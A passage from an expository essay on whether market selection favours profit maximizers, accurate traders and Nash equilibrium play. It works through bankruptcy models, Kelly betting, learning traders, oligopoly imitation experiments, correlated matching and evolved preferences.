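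If some investors are instead wrong, whether a bad firm survives depends on whether the people who believe in it keep their wealth. In one example, there are two efficient technologies and a third that produces a fifth less than the second. One investor always puts 87.5 per cent of their money into the first technology and the rest into the third. Another investor always expects equilibrium prices, and ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94 per cent of it. If they start with less, the first investor's mistakes push prices away from equilibrium, the second investor's forecasts become wrong too, and the inefficient technology stays in use.

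The example depends on how the second investor splits money between two firms that seem equally good, and Blume and Easley say that other rules for splitting it would let this investor win from any starting point. An investor who could predict the effects of everybody else's mistakes would also do well. In their examples with logarithmic utility (which makes investors maximize the growth rate of their wealth), investors who can do this drive out those who put money into badly run firms. Blume and Easley object that this assumes a very accurate forecaster without explaining where one would come from, and I know of no answer within the selection argument.

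### Why profit maximizers go bankrupt

Prices and capital in these examples follow fixed laws, but real firms also face luck. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random and which fails when its reserves reach zero. They define profit as the expected total of payouts to the owners, discounted at the rate of interest, and prove that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually.

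Money in reserve protects the firm against a run of losses, but the owners would like to have it now. The larger the reserve, the less protection another dollar adds, so beyond some level a dollar is worth more to the owners if it is paid out. The best policy is to pay out only the money above that level. Because the reserve never exceeds this fixed level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up.

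Suppose a firm earns 2 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 million, and starts with 10 million in reserve. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the profit-maximizing ceiling is about 16.8 million. Now compare a cautious firm with the same earnings that pays out a steady 1 million a year and keeps the rest. Dutta and Radner give the chance that such a firm never fails as

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*]

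where *m* is average earnings, *w* the payout, *y* the starting reserve and *s* the variance of earnings. Here the chance is 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71 per cent. For the profit maximizer it is zero. But the profit maximizer's owners can expect payouts worth 32.7 million today, and the cautious firm's owners only 16.1 million. Bankruptcy is part of the plan that serves the owners best, and nobody has made a mistake.

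Dutta and Radner show that investors can still fund the cautious firm. If firms differ in how productive they are, the market return is what the least productive funded firm can offer. A more productive firm can pay that return and have money left over, which its manager can use to build up reserves. The exception is a market where anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Competition for funds would then leave no surplus, and only profit maximizers would get financing.

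The effect is weaker over ordinary spans of time. The profit maximizer in the example lasts 116 years on average, though a standard deviation of 6 million would cut this to about 38 years. If ten firms of each kind start up every year, the number of profit maximizers levels off at around 1,160. The number of cautious firms that will never fail grows by about seven a year without limit, and passes 1,160 after some 160 years. The theorem refutes the claim that selection must favour profit maximizers in the long run, but it doesn't imply that they will be rare in a thirty-year-old industry.

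Markets may also fail to select profit maximizers when firms have market power. Schaffer points out in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that such a firm can outlast its rivals by giving up profit in a way that hurts them more than it hurts the firm itself.

### Expected profit and the growth of wealth

In a simple repeated bet, the stake that maximizes expected profit can differ from the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. A gambler wins 60 per cent of the time, and each win pays as much as the stake. Staking everything every round gives the highest expected return, but a single loss ends the game, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent.

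The growth rate of wealth over many rounds depends on the average of its logarithm, because gains and losses multiply. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth, that average is

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

which is highest at *f* = 0.2.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected return per round | Long-run growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
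| 10 per cent | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20 per cent | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40 per cent | 8% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 100 per cent | 20% | ruin | 0 |

A gambler who stakes 40 per cent of his wealth on each bet has twice the expected return of one who stakes 20 per cent, but he slowly goes broke. The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, maximizes the growth of wealth.

How long a group of gamblers who stake everything survives depends on whether they share the same luck. If a million of them make separate bets, about 6,000 are left after ten rounds with 1,024 each, so the group has six times what it started with. A million who stake 20 per cent have only about one and a half times as much as they started with. For a while, then, the reckless strategy gains ground in the population even as it ruins nearly everyone who uses it. After 28 rounds, we would expect fewer than one of the million reckless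 gamblers to be left. If they all bet on the same event, the first loss wipes out the whole group. Investors in a market are closer to this second case, since a recession or a fall in share prices hits many of them together.

### Traders with correct beliefs

In a market, unlike a casino, the odds depend on what the other traders do. Suppose one asset pays off if the year is wet and another if it is dry, and 60 per cent of years are wet. Each year, traders put all their wealth into the two assets. Ann always puts 60 per cent of hers into the wet asset, and Bob always puts in 50 per cent. If they are equally rich, the wet asset costs 0.55 and the dry asset 0.45, because each asset's price is the average of the fractions that traders put into it, weighted by their wealth.

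In a wet year Ann's wealth is multiplied by 0.60/0.55 and Bob's by 0.50/0.55. In a dry year Bob gains on her. Over many years Ann's wealth grows relative to Bob's by about 2 per cent a year, whatever the prices are. If she starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, she will have half after roughly 230 years.

Each year, a trader's share of wealth changes by a factor equal to the trader's own result divided by the market average, which is the replicator equation in discrete steps. Norman finds that, in a more general setting, the replicator equation also describes how consumers' shares of total consumption change if utility is logarithmic and a Markov condition holds.

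Ann need not know anything about the weather. If she puts 60 per cent of her wealth into the wet asset out of habit, she does just as well as a statistician who chooses the same share. Carl knows the probabilities but still fails, because he maximizes expected wealth. At a price of 0.55, the wet asset has an expected return of 9 per cent, so he puts everything into it and loses it all in the first dry year.

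Blume and Easley report that they proved a general version of this in 1992. The market selects whichever trader's share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. If there is only one such trader, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices are then the same as if nobody else existed. A trader can achieve the highest growth rate by dividing investments in proportion to the true probabilities, as Ann does, and saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anybody else. Some perfectly rational traders do neither, and they can be driven out by traders following rules that no rational trader would adopt.

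Later theorems are kinder to rational traders. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. They found that if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, and all traders are equally patient, then a trader who survives alongside one with correct beliefs must have correct beliefs too, at least eventually. Attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. (The theorems leave out people like Carl, who would risk having nothing at all to consume.)

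The reason is that traders sell claims on futures they consider almost impossible. A trader who is sure that half of all years are wet sees practically no chance of a long history in which 60 per cent are, so they gladly give up consumption in that history in exchange for more in the ones they expect. When 60 per cent of years do turn out to be wet, the trader has already sold their claim to consumption in that history.

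Markets can fail to select traders with correct beliefs if some claims can't be traded. Optimists may then push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders prefer to spend more now and save less. That choice suits their preferences, but their share of wealth shrinks. Selection also depends on patience, since an impatient trader with correct beliefs can lose to a patient one whose beliefs are slightly off.

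### Traders who have to learn

Few traders start out with the right probabilities. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare two ways traders can learn. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of possible models of the world and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. A no-regret learner has no model and adjusts its portfolio based on its past performance. Its regret is the difference between the growth of the best fixed portfolio in hindsight and the growth it achieved. "No regret" means that this difference, averaged over time, goes to zero.

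Computer scientists usually count that as success, but it isn't enough for a trader to survive in a market. Easley and colleagues prove that a trader survives only if its total regret, not just its average regret, stays within a constant of every competitor's. Suppose a learner's total regret after *T* rounds is half the logarithm of *T*, while a rival's stays constant. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has lost less than a twentieth of a per cent per round on average. Yet its wealth relative to the rival's has fallen to about a hundredth of its initial level and will keep falling toward zero.

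A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the true one drives no-regret learners out of the market. But if the true model is missing from the list, the Bayesian keeps losing a little in every round and the no-regret learner wins. The same happens if the Bayesian makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old, even if the errors average zero.

These results, too, apply to the very long run. If the true chance of a wet year is 60 per cent and the closest model on the Bayesian's list puts it at 59, the Bayesian loses about 0.02 per cent a round. On the figures above, it would stay ahead of the no-regret learner for about 24,000 rounds, which is about seven hours for a program that trades every second but 24,000 years for somebody who rebalances a pension once a year.

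### When simple rules survive because they are cheap

In the models discussed so far, traders with wrong beliefs lose because they bet against traders with better ones, and being right costs nothing. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang 2026) instead makes being right costly. Disciplined traders in its model profit from the mispricing that others cause, but pay more for information and analysis. They also benefit traders who rely on rules of thumb, by keeping prices closer to what assets are worth and making it easier to buy and sell.

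In Zhang's numerical example, if *x* is the share of disciplined traders, a disciplined trader earns 1.6 − *x* and a rule-of-thumb trader earns 1 + 0.6*x*. They earn the same when 37.5 per cent of traders are disciplined, and under the replicator equation, the market moves to this share from any mixed starting point. Like the bold traders in the trading game, disciplined traders do worse as they become more common. If cheaper computing removed their extra cost of 0.4, their share would rise to 62.5 per cent. Disciplined trading would have to cost 0.6 less than rule-of-thumb trading to eliminate the other traders.

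At the resting point, both kinds of trader earn the same, so a rule-of-thumb trader would gain nothing by becoming disciplined. The market is in Nash equilibrium, and "bounded rationality" describes only how some traders decide. If the two kinds harm each other instead, the mixture is unstable, and the starting shares determine which kind takes over.

The model's weakness is that Zhang assumes the payoffs. It has no prices and uses no market data. It shows that simple rules can persist if their users gain enough from the presence of better-informed traders, but not whether they gain that much. In the models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, where trades determine prices, people who bet on wrong probabilities usually lose money.

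### Evidence from industries

Field studies can show what markets reward, but data on firms usually record sales in money, which mixes up how efficiently a plant works with how much it can charge. Suppose one plant makes 110 tonnes and sells them at 0.90 a tonne, while another makes 100 tonnes from the same inputs and sells them at 1. The first plant is more efficient but looks slightly worse, because its sales are 99 and the other's are 100.

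Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying American industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Efficient producers tended to charge less, so earlier studies, which measured productivity by revenue, had combined the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and understated both. New plants were about as efficient as old ones, often slightly more so, and tended to charge lower prices, but they had much weaker demand.

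So selection in these industries favors profitable plants, and efficiency is only one part of profitability. A plant with loyal customers can outlive a more efficient newcomer that hasn't found any yet. This fits Alchian's criterion of positive profit well. A better method also spreads slowly if each new plant that uses it must first take years to build up demand.

*Who Thinks about the Competition?* (Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao, 2011) examines how well managers anticipate their rivals, which is closer to equilibrium reasoning. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US local telephone service to competition, new companies had to decide which cities to enter. A city that looks attractive to one entrant looks attractive to the others too, so a manager who ignores them may end up in a crowded market. Goldfarb and Xiao found that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter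 markets with fewer competitors. Their estimates of how well each manager anticipated rivals' choices also helped predict which firms later did well.

Many of the new companies soon failed, and average measured strategic ability was higher after the shakeout, as we would expect if selection removed managers who misjudged their competitors. This took only a few years, rather than the centuries in some of the examples above. Entering a city is a large and risky investment, so one bad decision could do serious damage. But the managers who stayed may also have learned, and we can't determine from the higher average how much of the change came from learning. The study also suggests that Nash equilibrium describes a mature industry better than a new one.

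Electricity generators in Texas offered power in a spot market by submitting schedules of how much they would sell at each price. In 2008, Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used estimates of the generators' costs and data on their rivals' offers to calculate the most profitable schedule for each firm, then compared it with the actual one. They found that the large firms came close to maximizing profit, but many small firms raised their asking price so steeply as quantity increased that they sold far less than they profitably could have.

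*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) used the same market to estimate how far each firm thought through its rivals' behaviour, and found that larger firms did so more thoroughly. The small firms' bidding raised the cost of producing electricity, because cheap plants stood idle while more expensive ones ran. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that a merger could improve efficiency if it transferred a small firm's plants to a more sophisticated bidder without making the market much more concentrated.

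Selection did little to correct these bids during the study period. Only a small part of the electricity sold in Texas passed through the spot market, so a firm could bid badly there and still earn enough from its long-term contracts to stay in business. Hiring people to bid well would also have cost a small firm more, relative to its potential gain, than it cost a large one. The small generators had very little at stake in their bids, unlike the telephone companies, whose survival depended on the decisions that Goldfarb and Xiao studied.

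## Small groups, sorted matching and visible preferences

A large electricity generator that offers more power lowers the price for its rivals as well as itself. The fourth premise of the selection argument, that everyone faces the same population whatever they do, leaves out such effects.

The premise fails in a market with two firms, since each faces only the other. It also fails when cooperative people mostly meet each other, or when players can see what kind of person they face and act accordingly. Selection can then keep a population in a state where any individual could earn more by changing strategy while everyone else kept theirs.

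### Earning less, but more than the rival

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 2 a unit, and the price is 14 − *Q* when they produce *Q* units between them. Each firm then makes a profit of 12 − *Q* on each unit it produces. If both produce 4 units, each earns 4 a unit, or 16 in total. These outputs are a Nash equilibrium. A firm that produces 3 or 5 units while its rival produces 4 earns only 15.

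Now one firm raises its output to 5, perhaps by mistake. It earns 15, one less than before, but its rival's profit drops by 4, to 12. If the less profitable firm copies the other, or is replaced by a newcomer that does, both firms end up producing 5. The process can then repeat.

| Outputs of the two firms | Margin | Profit of the first | Profit of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
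| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both firms produce 6, the price equals cost and the process stops. If one firm moves to another output *q*, the margin becomes 6 − *q*, and the mover's profit minus its rival's is (6 − *q*)(*q* − 6), or −(*q* − 6)². This is negative for every *q* other than 6, so the mover does worse than its rival. Yet either firm could raise its own profit from 0 to 9 by cutting its output to 3, its best response. Its rival would then make 18, so selection would favour the rival's output.

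Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome, after Léon Walras. They usually expect it when there are many firms, each too small to affect the price. Alós-Ferrer and Ania, in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, study a wider class of games in which a player's payoff depends on its own strategy and on a total over all players, such as industry output. They give conditions under which evolution leads players to act as if their own choices did not affect the total.

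The usual definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy misses this effect because it assumes an infinite population, where a single mutant can't change the incumbents' average earnings. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations. With two players, strategy *p* meets the extended definition if *u*(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*(*q*, *p*) for every *q*, so that no mutant earns more than the incumbent it plays against. Such a *p* is a Nash equilibrium strategy of a different game, in which each player's payoff is its own earnings minus the other's (*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, 2010).

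Schaffer called such behaviour spiteful, though it requires no ill will, since the firm that moved to 5 may have miscounted. Schaffer's objection to Friedman, published a year later, concerns firms with market power and depends on this kind of spiteful behaviour.

Spite weakens as the population grows. If *N* firms pair off at random and each pair shares a separate market like the one above, a firm that produces too much harms only one of the *N* − 1 others at a time. By Schaffer's test, the stable output is 12/(3 − 1/(*N* − 1)), which is 6 for two firms, 4.15 for ten and 4.01 for a hundred. The Nash equilibrium output of 4 is therefore a good prediction when many firms compete in separate pairs.

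Putting more firms into the *same* market does not have this effect. They all sell at one price, so as long as that price exceeds cost, the firm with the largest output earns the most, however many firms there are. (With a hundred firms, though, the Nash equilibrium total of 11.88 is almost the same as the competitive total of 12.) The result depends on whether the firms whose profits we compare are the ones that harm each other.

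Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, added a dynamic to Schaffer's idea. Firms in one market copy whatever output has been successful and occasionally try something else. If experiments are rare enough, the firms nearly always produce the competitive output in the long run. In the duopoly, one experiment is enough to move both firms from any other shared output to the competitive output of 6, because a firm that tries 6 earns more than its rival and the rival copies it. Moving away from 6 takes two experiments at once. If each firm experiments in one period out of a thousand, both will experiment in the same period about once in a million periods.

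This result depends on the firms being identical. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) shows that it no longer holds if fixed costs differ even slightly. Every state in which all firms produce the same amount then occurs some of the time. Suppose one duopolist's fixed costs are 1 lower than the other's. If it cuts its output from 6 to 5.5, it earns 2.75 before fixed costs and its rival earns 3, but its profit after fixed costs is still higher. The rival attributes this to the new output and copies it. In laboratory markets with unequal fixed costs, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

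### Who copies whom in laboratory markets

The theory implies that showing firms their rivals' profits should make a market more competitive. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested this on 120 students in Berlin. The students were put in groups of four, and each chose an output over 40 periods in a market with a price of 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the group's total output, and a unit cost of 1. Total output would be 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium, 99 in the competitive outcome and 49.5 under a cartel that maximized joint profit. In each period, a student had a two-in-three chance of being allowed to change output. The five versions of the experiment differed in what the students knew.

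| Knowledge of the market | Feedback about rivals | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| demand and costs | total output only | 83 |
| demand and costs | each rival's output and profit | 92 |
| a rough outline | each rival's output and profit | 96 |
| none | each rival's output and profit | 139 |
| none | none | 94 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison. These students knew the same things about the market, and the ones who could also see their rivals' profits produced significantly more. The third row comes closest to the competitive prediction, and Huck and colleagues emphasize the match. But students who knew nothing about their rivals, and so could not copy them, produced nearly as much. Over the last 35 periods the two averages were 105 and 102. Much of the high output in the third row may therefore come from not knowing the market rather than from imitation.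 (The students in the fourth row lost money in almost every period. Huck and colleagues suspected that they had not understood the situation, and added the version with a rough outline for that reason.)

Few students were consistent imitators. Of the 24 who knew the market and could see their rivals' results, 16 detectably adjusted their output toward the best response, and only 6 toward the output of the most profitable firm. But as long as the price is above cost, an imitator who produces a lot earns more than the others in the same market, which tempts them to copy the imitator.

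Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Joep Sonnemans ran a similar test with three firms in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (2002). Their subjects all knew the market and played for 100 periods. One group saw only total output, another saw each rival's output, and a third saw each rival's profit as well. *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (Bigoni, 2008) summarizes the results. Markets often reached the competitive outcome only when subjects could see profits. Those who saw only total output settled only at the Nash equilibrium. Collusion, in which firms hold output down to keep the price up, was also a stable outcome in both groups that saw individual outputs. Seeing what each rival does makes it easier to copy the most profitable one, but also to notice when a rival holds output down and respond to it.

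An experiment by Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, comes closest to separating the harm to rivals from imitation itself. Suppose firms in the duopoly compare themselves with firms in other markets instead of with their own rival. A firm that raises its output from 4 to 5 earns 15, while firms elsewhere that produce 4 against 4 still earn 16. Nobody would copy the move, so the Nash equilibrium survives. Apesteguia and colleagues prove for a range of imitation rules that, in their game, copying one's opponents leads to the competitive outcome, while copying one's counterparts in other groups leads to Nash equilibrium.

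Apesteguia and colleagues had 162 students play for 60 periods in a Bonn laboratory, in populations of nine. Each period, the computer divided each population into three new groups of three. The students chose from five outputs between 20 and 40, without knowing how payoffs depended on output. The Nash equilibrium output was 30 and the competitive output was 40. For comparison, the researchers simulated players who copied the output with the best result they saw four-fifths of the time and chose at random otherwise.

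| Whose results players could see | Average output of students | Average output of simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| their opponents' | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| both | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| their counterparts' in other groups | 30.3 | 30.3 |

The order is as predicted, and the differences are statistically significant but much smaller than in the simulation. The last row is weaker evidence for Nash equilibrium than it looks, because students who picked among the five outputs at random would have averaged 29.8, and the actual choices varied about as much as random ones. Individual decisions are more informative. Students who watched their counterparts chose the most successful output they had just seen 48 per cent of the time, against about 35 per cent for simulated random players. Students who watched their opponents did so 59 per cent of the time. About a tenth of all students copied the most successful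 output in more than four-fifths of their decisions.

Not every experiment finds imitation. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) describe their subjects as "rather reluctant to imitate". According to Bigoni, they expected more copying as they made the market progressively harder to understand and highlighted the most profitable firm's output, but if anything they found less. Bigoni also describes an experiment by Stephen Rassenti and colleagues in which five firms had different costs and showed no sign of imitation. This is less surprising, because an output that suits a low-cost firm may be a bad choice for a high-cost one. In Bigoni's own experiment, players had to choose which information to look at. Best responses to rivals' last outputs explained their behaviour best, but players who looked at what individual rivals did tended to copy the most successful one, which made their markets more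 competitive.

### What happens after fifty periods

These experiments lasted at most 100 periods. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) ran markets for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. The 72 students saw everyone's output and profit after every period but did not know the payoff function. They met new rivals every 400 periods.

| Median output per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
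|---|---|---|
| periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| *competitive outcome* | 6 | 4 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | 3 | 2.67 |
| *full collusion* | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first 50 periods the markets moved toward the competitive outcome, as in the shorter experiments. Output then fell past the Nash equilibrium without settling there, and pairs of firms came close to full collusion. The students never learned their best responses. When asked, most did not realize that the best reply to the Nash equilibrium output was that same output.

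The students changed how they copied. In the early periods of the two-firm markets, they moved toward the highest output they saw, with an estimated weight of 0.59. By the end this weight had fallen to 0.10, and they moved toward their rival's output whether it was high or low. In the earlier duopoly, a firm whose rival matches every change earns (12 − 2*q*)*q*, which is highest when both produce 3 and earn 18. A firm raising its output from 3 to 4.5 would earn 20.25 for one period, but only 13.5 once its rival followed. Matching took output below the Nash equilibrium, whereas imitating the most profitable firm had taken it above.

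In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), a comment under the same title, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment with groups of two and four firms, using the demand and costs of the Berlin study. Three of the six pairs sustained collusion, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the six groups of four became permanently collusive. In the last 400 periods, the firms in these groups averaged 22.2 units each, between the Nash equilibrium output of 19.8 and the competitive output of 24.75, and three of the groups never came down to the Nash equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain in a larger group, where one firm's cut in output is a smaller part of what the others see.

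### When like meets like

In a small market, each firm faces its rival's output and never its own. The opposite happens when individuals are especially likely to meet others who use the same strategy, for example because they live near relatives or choose whom they interact with.

Suppose each person can pay 1 to give a partner 3. If both cooperate by paying, each gets 2, and if neither does, both get nothing. A person who defects by keeping the money earns 1 more than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so cooperation is strictly dominated. It dies out in a population whose members meet at random.

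Now let *r* be the extra chance of meeting one's own type, measured as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of doing so. If cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, a cooperator meets another with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. Their average payoffs are

cooperator: 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − 1

defector: 3(1 − *r*)*x*

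The difference is 3*r* − 1, whatever the value of *x*. If *r* is greater than one third, cooperation spreads until everyone cooperates, even if cooperators are very rare at first. In general, cooperation spreads if *r* times the benefit exceeds the cost. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who derived it in the 1960s for animals that help their relatives. Between full siblings, *r* is one half.

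A population of cooperators with *r* = ½ is stable but not in Nash equilibrium. Everyone earns 2, and one person could earn 3 by keeping the money while the partner still paid. But mutants who always defect would meet another defector half the time and average only 1.5. The results differ because we find a best response by changing one person's strategy and holding the partner's fixed, while under selection the competing types meet different partners.

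The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1994 that if pairing is correlated in this way, a strictly dominated strategy can take over the whole population under the replicator equation. He linked the result to Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational choice, which values an act by what we should expect given that someone performs it, even if the act is only a sign of the outcome and not its cause. Many philosophers think this is the wrong way to decide, since a person can't make a stranger cooperate by cooperating. But the same calculation correctly gives how fast a type grows, because cooperators as a group have better partners, whether or not any of them caused it.

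The process that sorts cooperators together can also cancel the benefits of sorting. If offspring stay near their parents, cooperators have cooperative neighbours but also compete with them for space. The mathematician Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that, in a simple model, this competition exactly cancels the benefit of having cooperative neighbours.

Sorting also changes the mixture of bold and cautious traders in the trading game. With the same *r*, the two types earn the same when the share of bold traders is 1.5 − 1/(1 − *r*). This share is one half at *r* = 0 and one quarter at *r* = 0.2. The average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.8 between these two cases because bold traders waste fewer deals. When *r* is ⅓ or more, bold traders disappear.

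The formula also explains why selection missed the equilibrium in the example with ten traders. Because nobody meets themselves, *r* is −1/(*N* − 1) in a population of *N*. For ten traders *r* is −1/9, and the formula gives a bold share of 0.6, which matches the six bold traders at which selection stopped.

A defender of the selection argument can reply that the cooperators *are* in Nash equilibrium, if we write down the right game. We can give each strategy a new payoff that is *r* times what it earns against itself plus (1 − *r*) times what it earns against the other player's strategy. With *r* = ½, the table becomes:

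| Redefined payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | 2 | 0.5 |
| a defector | 1.5 | 0 |

Cooperation now earns more in both columns, so it is the only equilibrium. The same reply works for the duopoly, where producing 6 is an equilibrium strategy if each firm's payoff is its profit minus its rival's.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it gives up much of what made the selection argument useful. An economist who knows only costs and demand can calculate the equilibrium of the game in profits, and the selection argument seemed to justify using it. To calculate the redefined equilibrium, the economist also needs separate evidence of who meets whom and whose profits are compared with whose. If we choose the new payoffs after seeing how people behave, we can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium.

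### Preferences that others can see

So far, individuals have carried fixed strategies. Suppose instead that they carry fixed preferences and choose the strategy that best satisfies those preferences. Selection still acts on the payoffs they earn, which may differ from what they want. Individuals who want exactly what selection rewards may not do best if others can see their preferences.

In the small bargaining game from the discussion of refusals, a proposer can offer 2 to each side or keep 3 and leave 1. A responder who cares only about money would accept 1, and a proposer who can see this will offer no more. A responder who visibly resents low offers, and would rather get nothing, receives 2. Resentment therefore raises the responder's payoff, as long as proposers can recognize it. If they can't, the responder sometimes loses 1 by refusing a low offer and never gets a better offer as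 a result. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this analysis, now called the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992 to explain why people reciprocate even when it leaves them worse off.

Managers who like large sales have a similar advantage in the duopoly. Suppose one manager values each unit sold at 3 in addition to the profit on it, the other wants only profit, and each knows what the other wants. The first produces 6, and the second reacts by producing only 3.

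| Profit to a firm whose manager wants | against a manager who wants profit | against a manager who also wants sales |
|---|---|---|
| profit | 16 | 9 |
| profit and sales | 18 | 10 |

The manager who also wants sales earns more profit against either kind of rival, so this preference spreads through a large population of such pairs, even though each firm's profit falls from 16 to 10. If managers can value sales to any degree, the stable value is 2.4 a unit, and each firm produces 4.8 and earns 11.52. Each manager chooses a best response given their own preferences, but the outputs are not a Nash equilibrium of the game in profits.

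If nobody can see preferences, this advantage disappears. A newcomer who wants only profit would respond to a rival's output of 4.8 by producing 3.6, and earn 12.96 while the others average 11.52. The rivals can't tell that they face a different kind of manager, so they don't produce more.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out both cases in 2007 for a large population whose members meet at random and in which any preference can appear. If preferences are invisible, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness, and every strict equilibrium is stable. This supports the original argument, since selection produces equilibrium play even though it acts only on what people want.

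If players see each other's preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must instead be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if both used it. Suppose everybody produces 4.8 and some newcomers appear who don't mind what they produce. Against the incumbents, they also produce 4.8 and earn the same 11.52. When two newcomers meet, they recognize each other, produce 3 each and earn 18 each. The newcomers therefore earn more on average than the incumbents, so the old outcome can't be stable. The preference for sales looked stable only because we had excluded these newcomers.

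The efficient outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the game where people can give up 1 to give their partner 3, suppose everyone prefers to cooperate with partners who are certain to cooperate and to defect against anyone else. If preferences are visible, a defector gets nothing from these people, while they each earn 2 when matched with one another, so cooperation lasts even though it is strictly dominated.

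Real preferences are partly visible. Dekel and colleagues found that their conclusions about outcomes in which nobody randomizes mostly still hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost perfectly hidden. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium, which is stable when preferences are completely hidden, may become unstable if there is any chance of seeing a partner's preferences.

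Visible preferences can also be faked. A responder who looks resentful but would accept a low offer receives 2, just as a truly resentful responder does, and still gains from a low offer made by accident because she accepts it. If fakes become common, proposers have reason to stop believing that responders who look resentful will reject low offers. Visible preferences can therefore protect behaviour that is not a best response, but only if they are hard to imitate.

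### Hidden preferences and sorted partners

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull combined the two ideas in 2013. In their model nobody can see preferences, but people may be likelier to meet their own type. They found that selection favours individuals who maximize a weighted average of two things: their own payoff given what the other player does, and the payoff they would get if the other player did the same as they do. With *x* for one's own strategy and *y* for the other's, this is

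(1 − *r*) *u*(*x*, *y*) + *r* *u*(*x*, *x*)

where the weight *r* is the degree of sorting. The expression is the redefined payoff from the previous discussion, now as something that people want. Alger and Weibull call those who want it *homo moralis*, since the second part resembles Kant's question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. When *r* is zero, only the first part remains, and selection favours people who simply maximize their own payoff.

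In the duopoly, two managers with this preference each produce 12/(3 + *r*).

| *r* | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| ⅓ | 3.6 | 17.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 |

Alger and Weibull assume a very large population and an *r* between 0 and 1, but putting *r* = −1/(*N* − 1) into the formula gives the outputs from Schaffer's test, including 6 for two firms. A single number, *r*, can therefore describe how far selection departs from the duopoly's Nash equilibrium, toward either spite or cooperation. Biologists can calculate *r* for relatives from the family tree, but for firms and strangers somebody has to measure who meets whom. Even a small *r* matters in some games, such as the trading game, where an *r* of 0.2 halves the share of bold traders.

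## Games in which selection never settles or keeps inferior strategies

Even in a large population whose members meet at random, selection may never reach an equilibrium. With three or more strategies, the share of the population using each one can keep cycling.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Let a win pay *a* and a loss cost *b*.

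| Payoff to | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −*b* | *a* |
| paper | *a* | 0 | −*b* |
| scissors | −*b* | *a* | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the only symmetric Nash equilibrium has a third of the population playing each strategy. If rock is too common, paper earns the most and spreads. That helps scissors spread, which then helps rock.

To find out whether these swings die down, let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors, and follow their product *xyz*. It is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and zero when any strategy is missing. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Under the replicator equation, that sum is the total of the three payoffs, *a* − *b*, minus three times the average payoff, (*a* − *b*)(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*). Because the shares add up to one, this simplifies to

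growth rate of *xyz* = ½(*a* − *b*)[(*x* − *y*)² + (*y* − *z*)² + (*z* − *x*)²]

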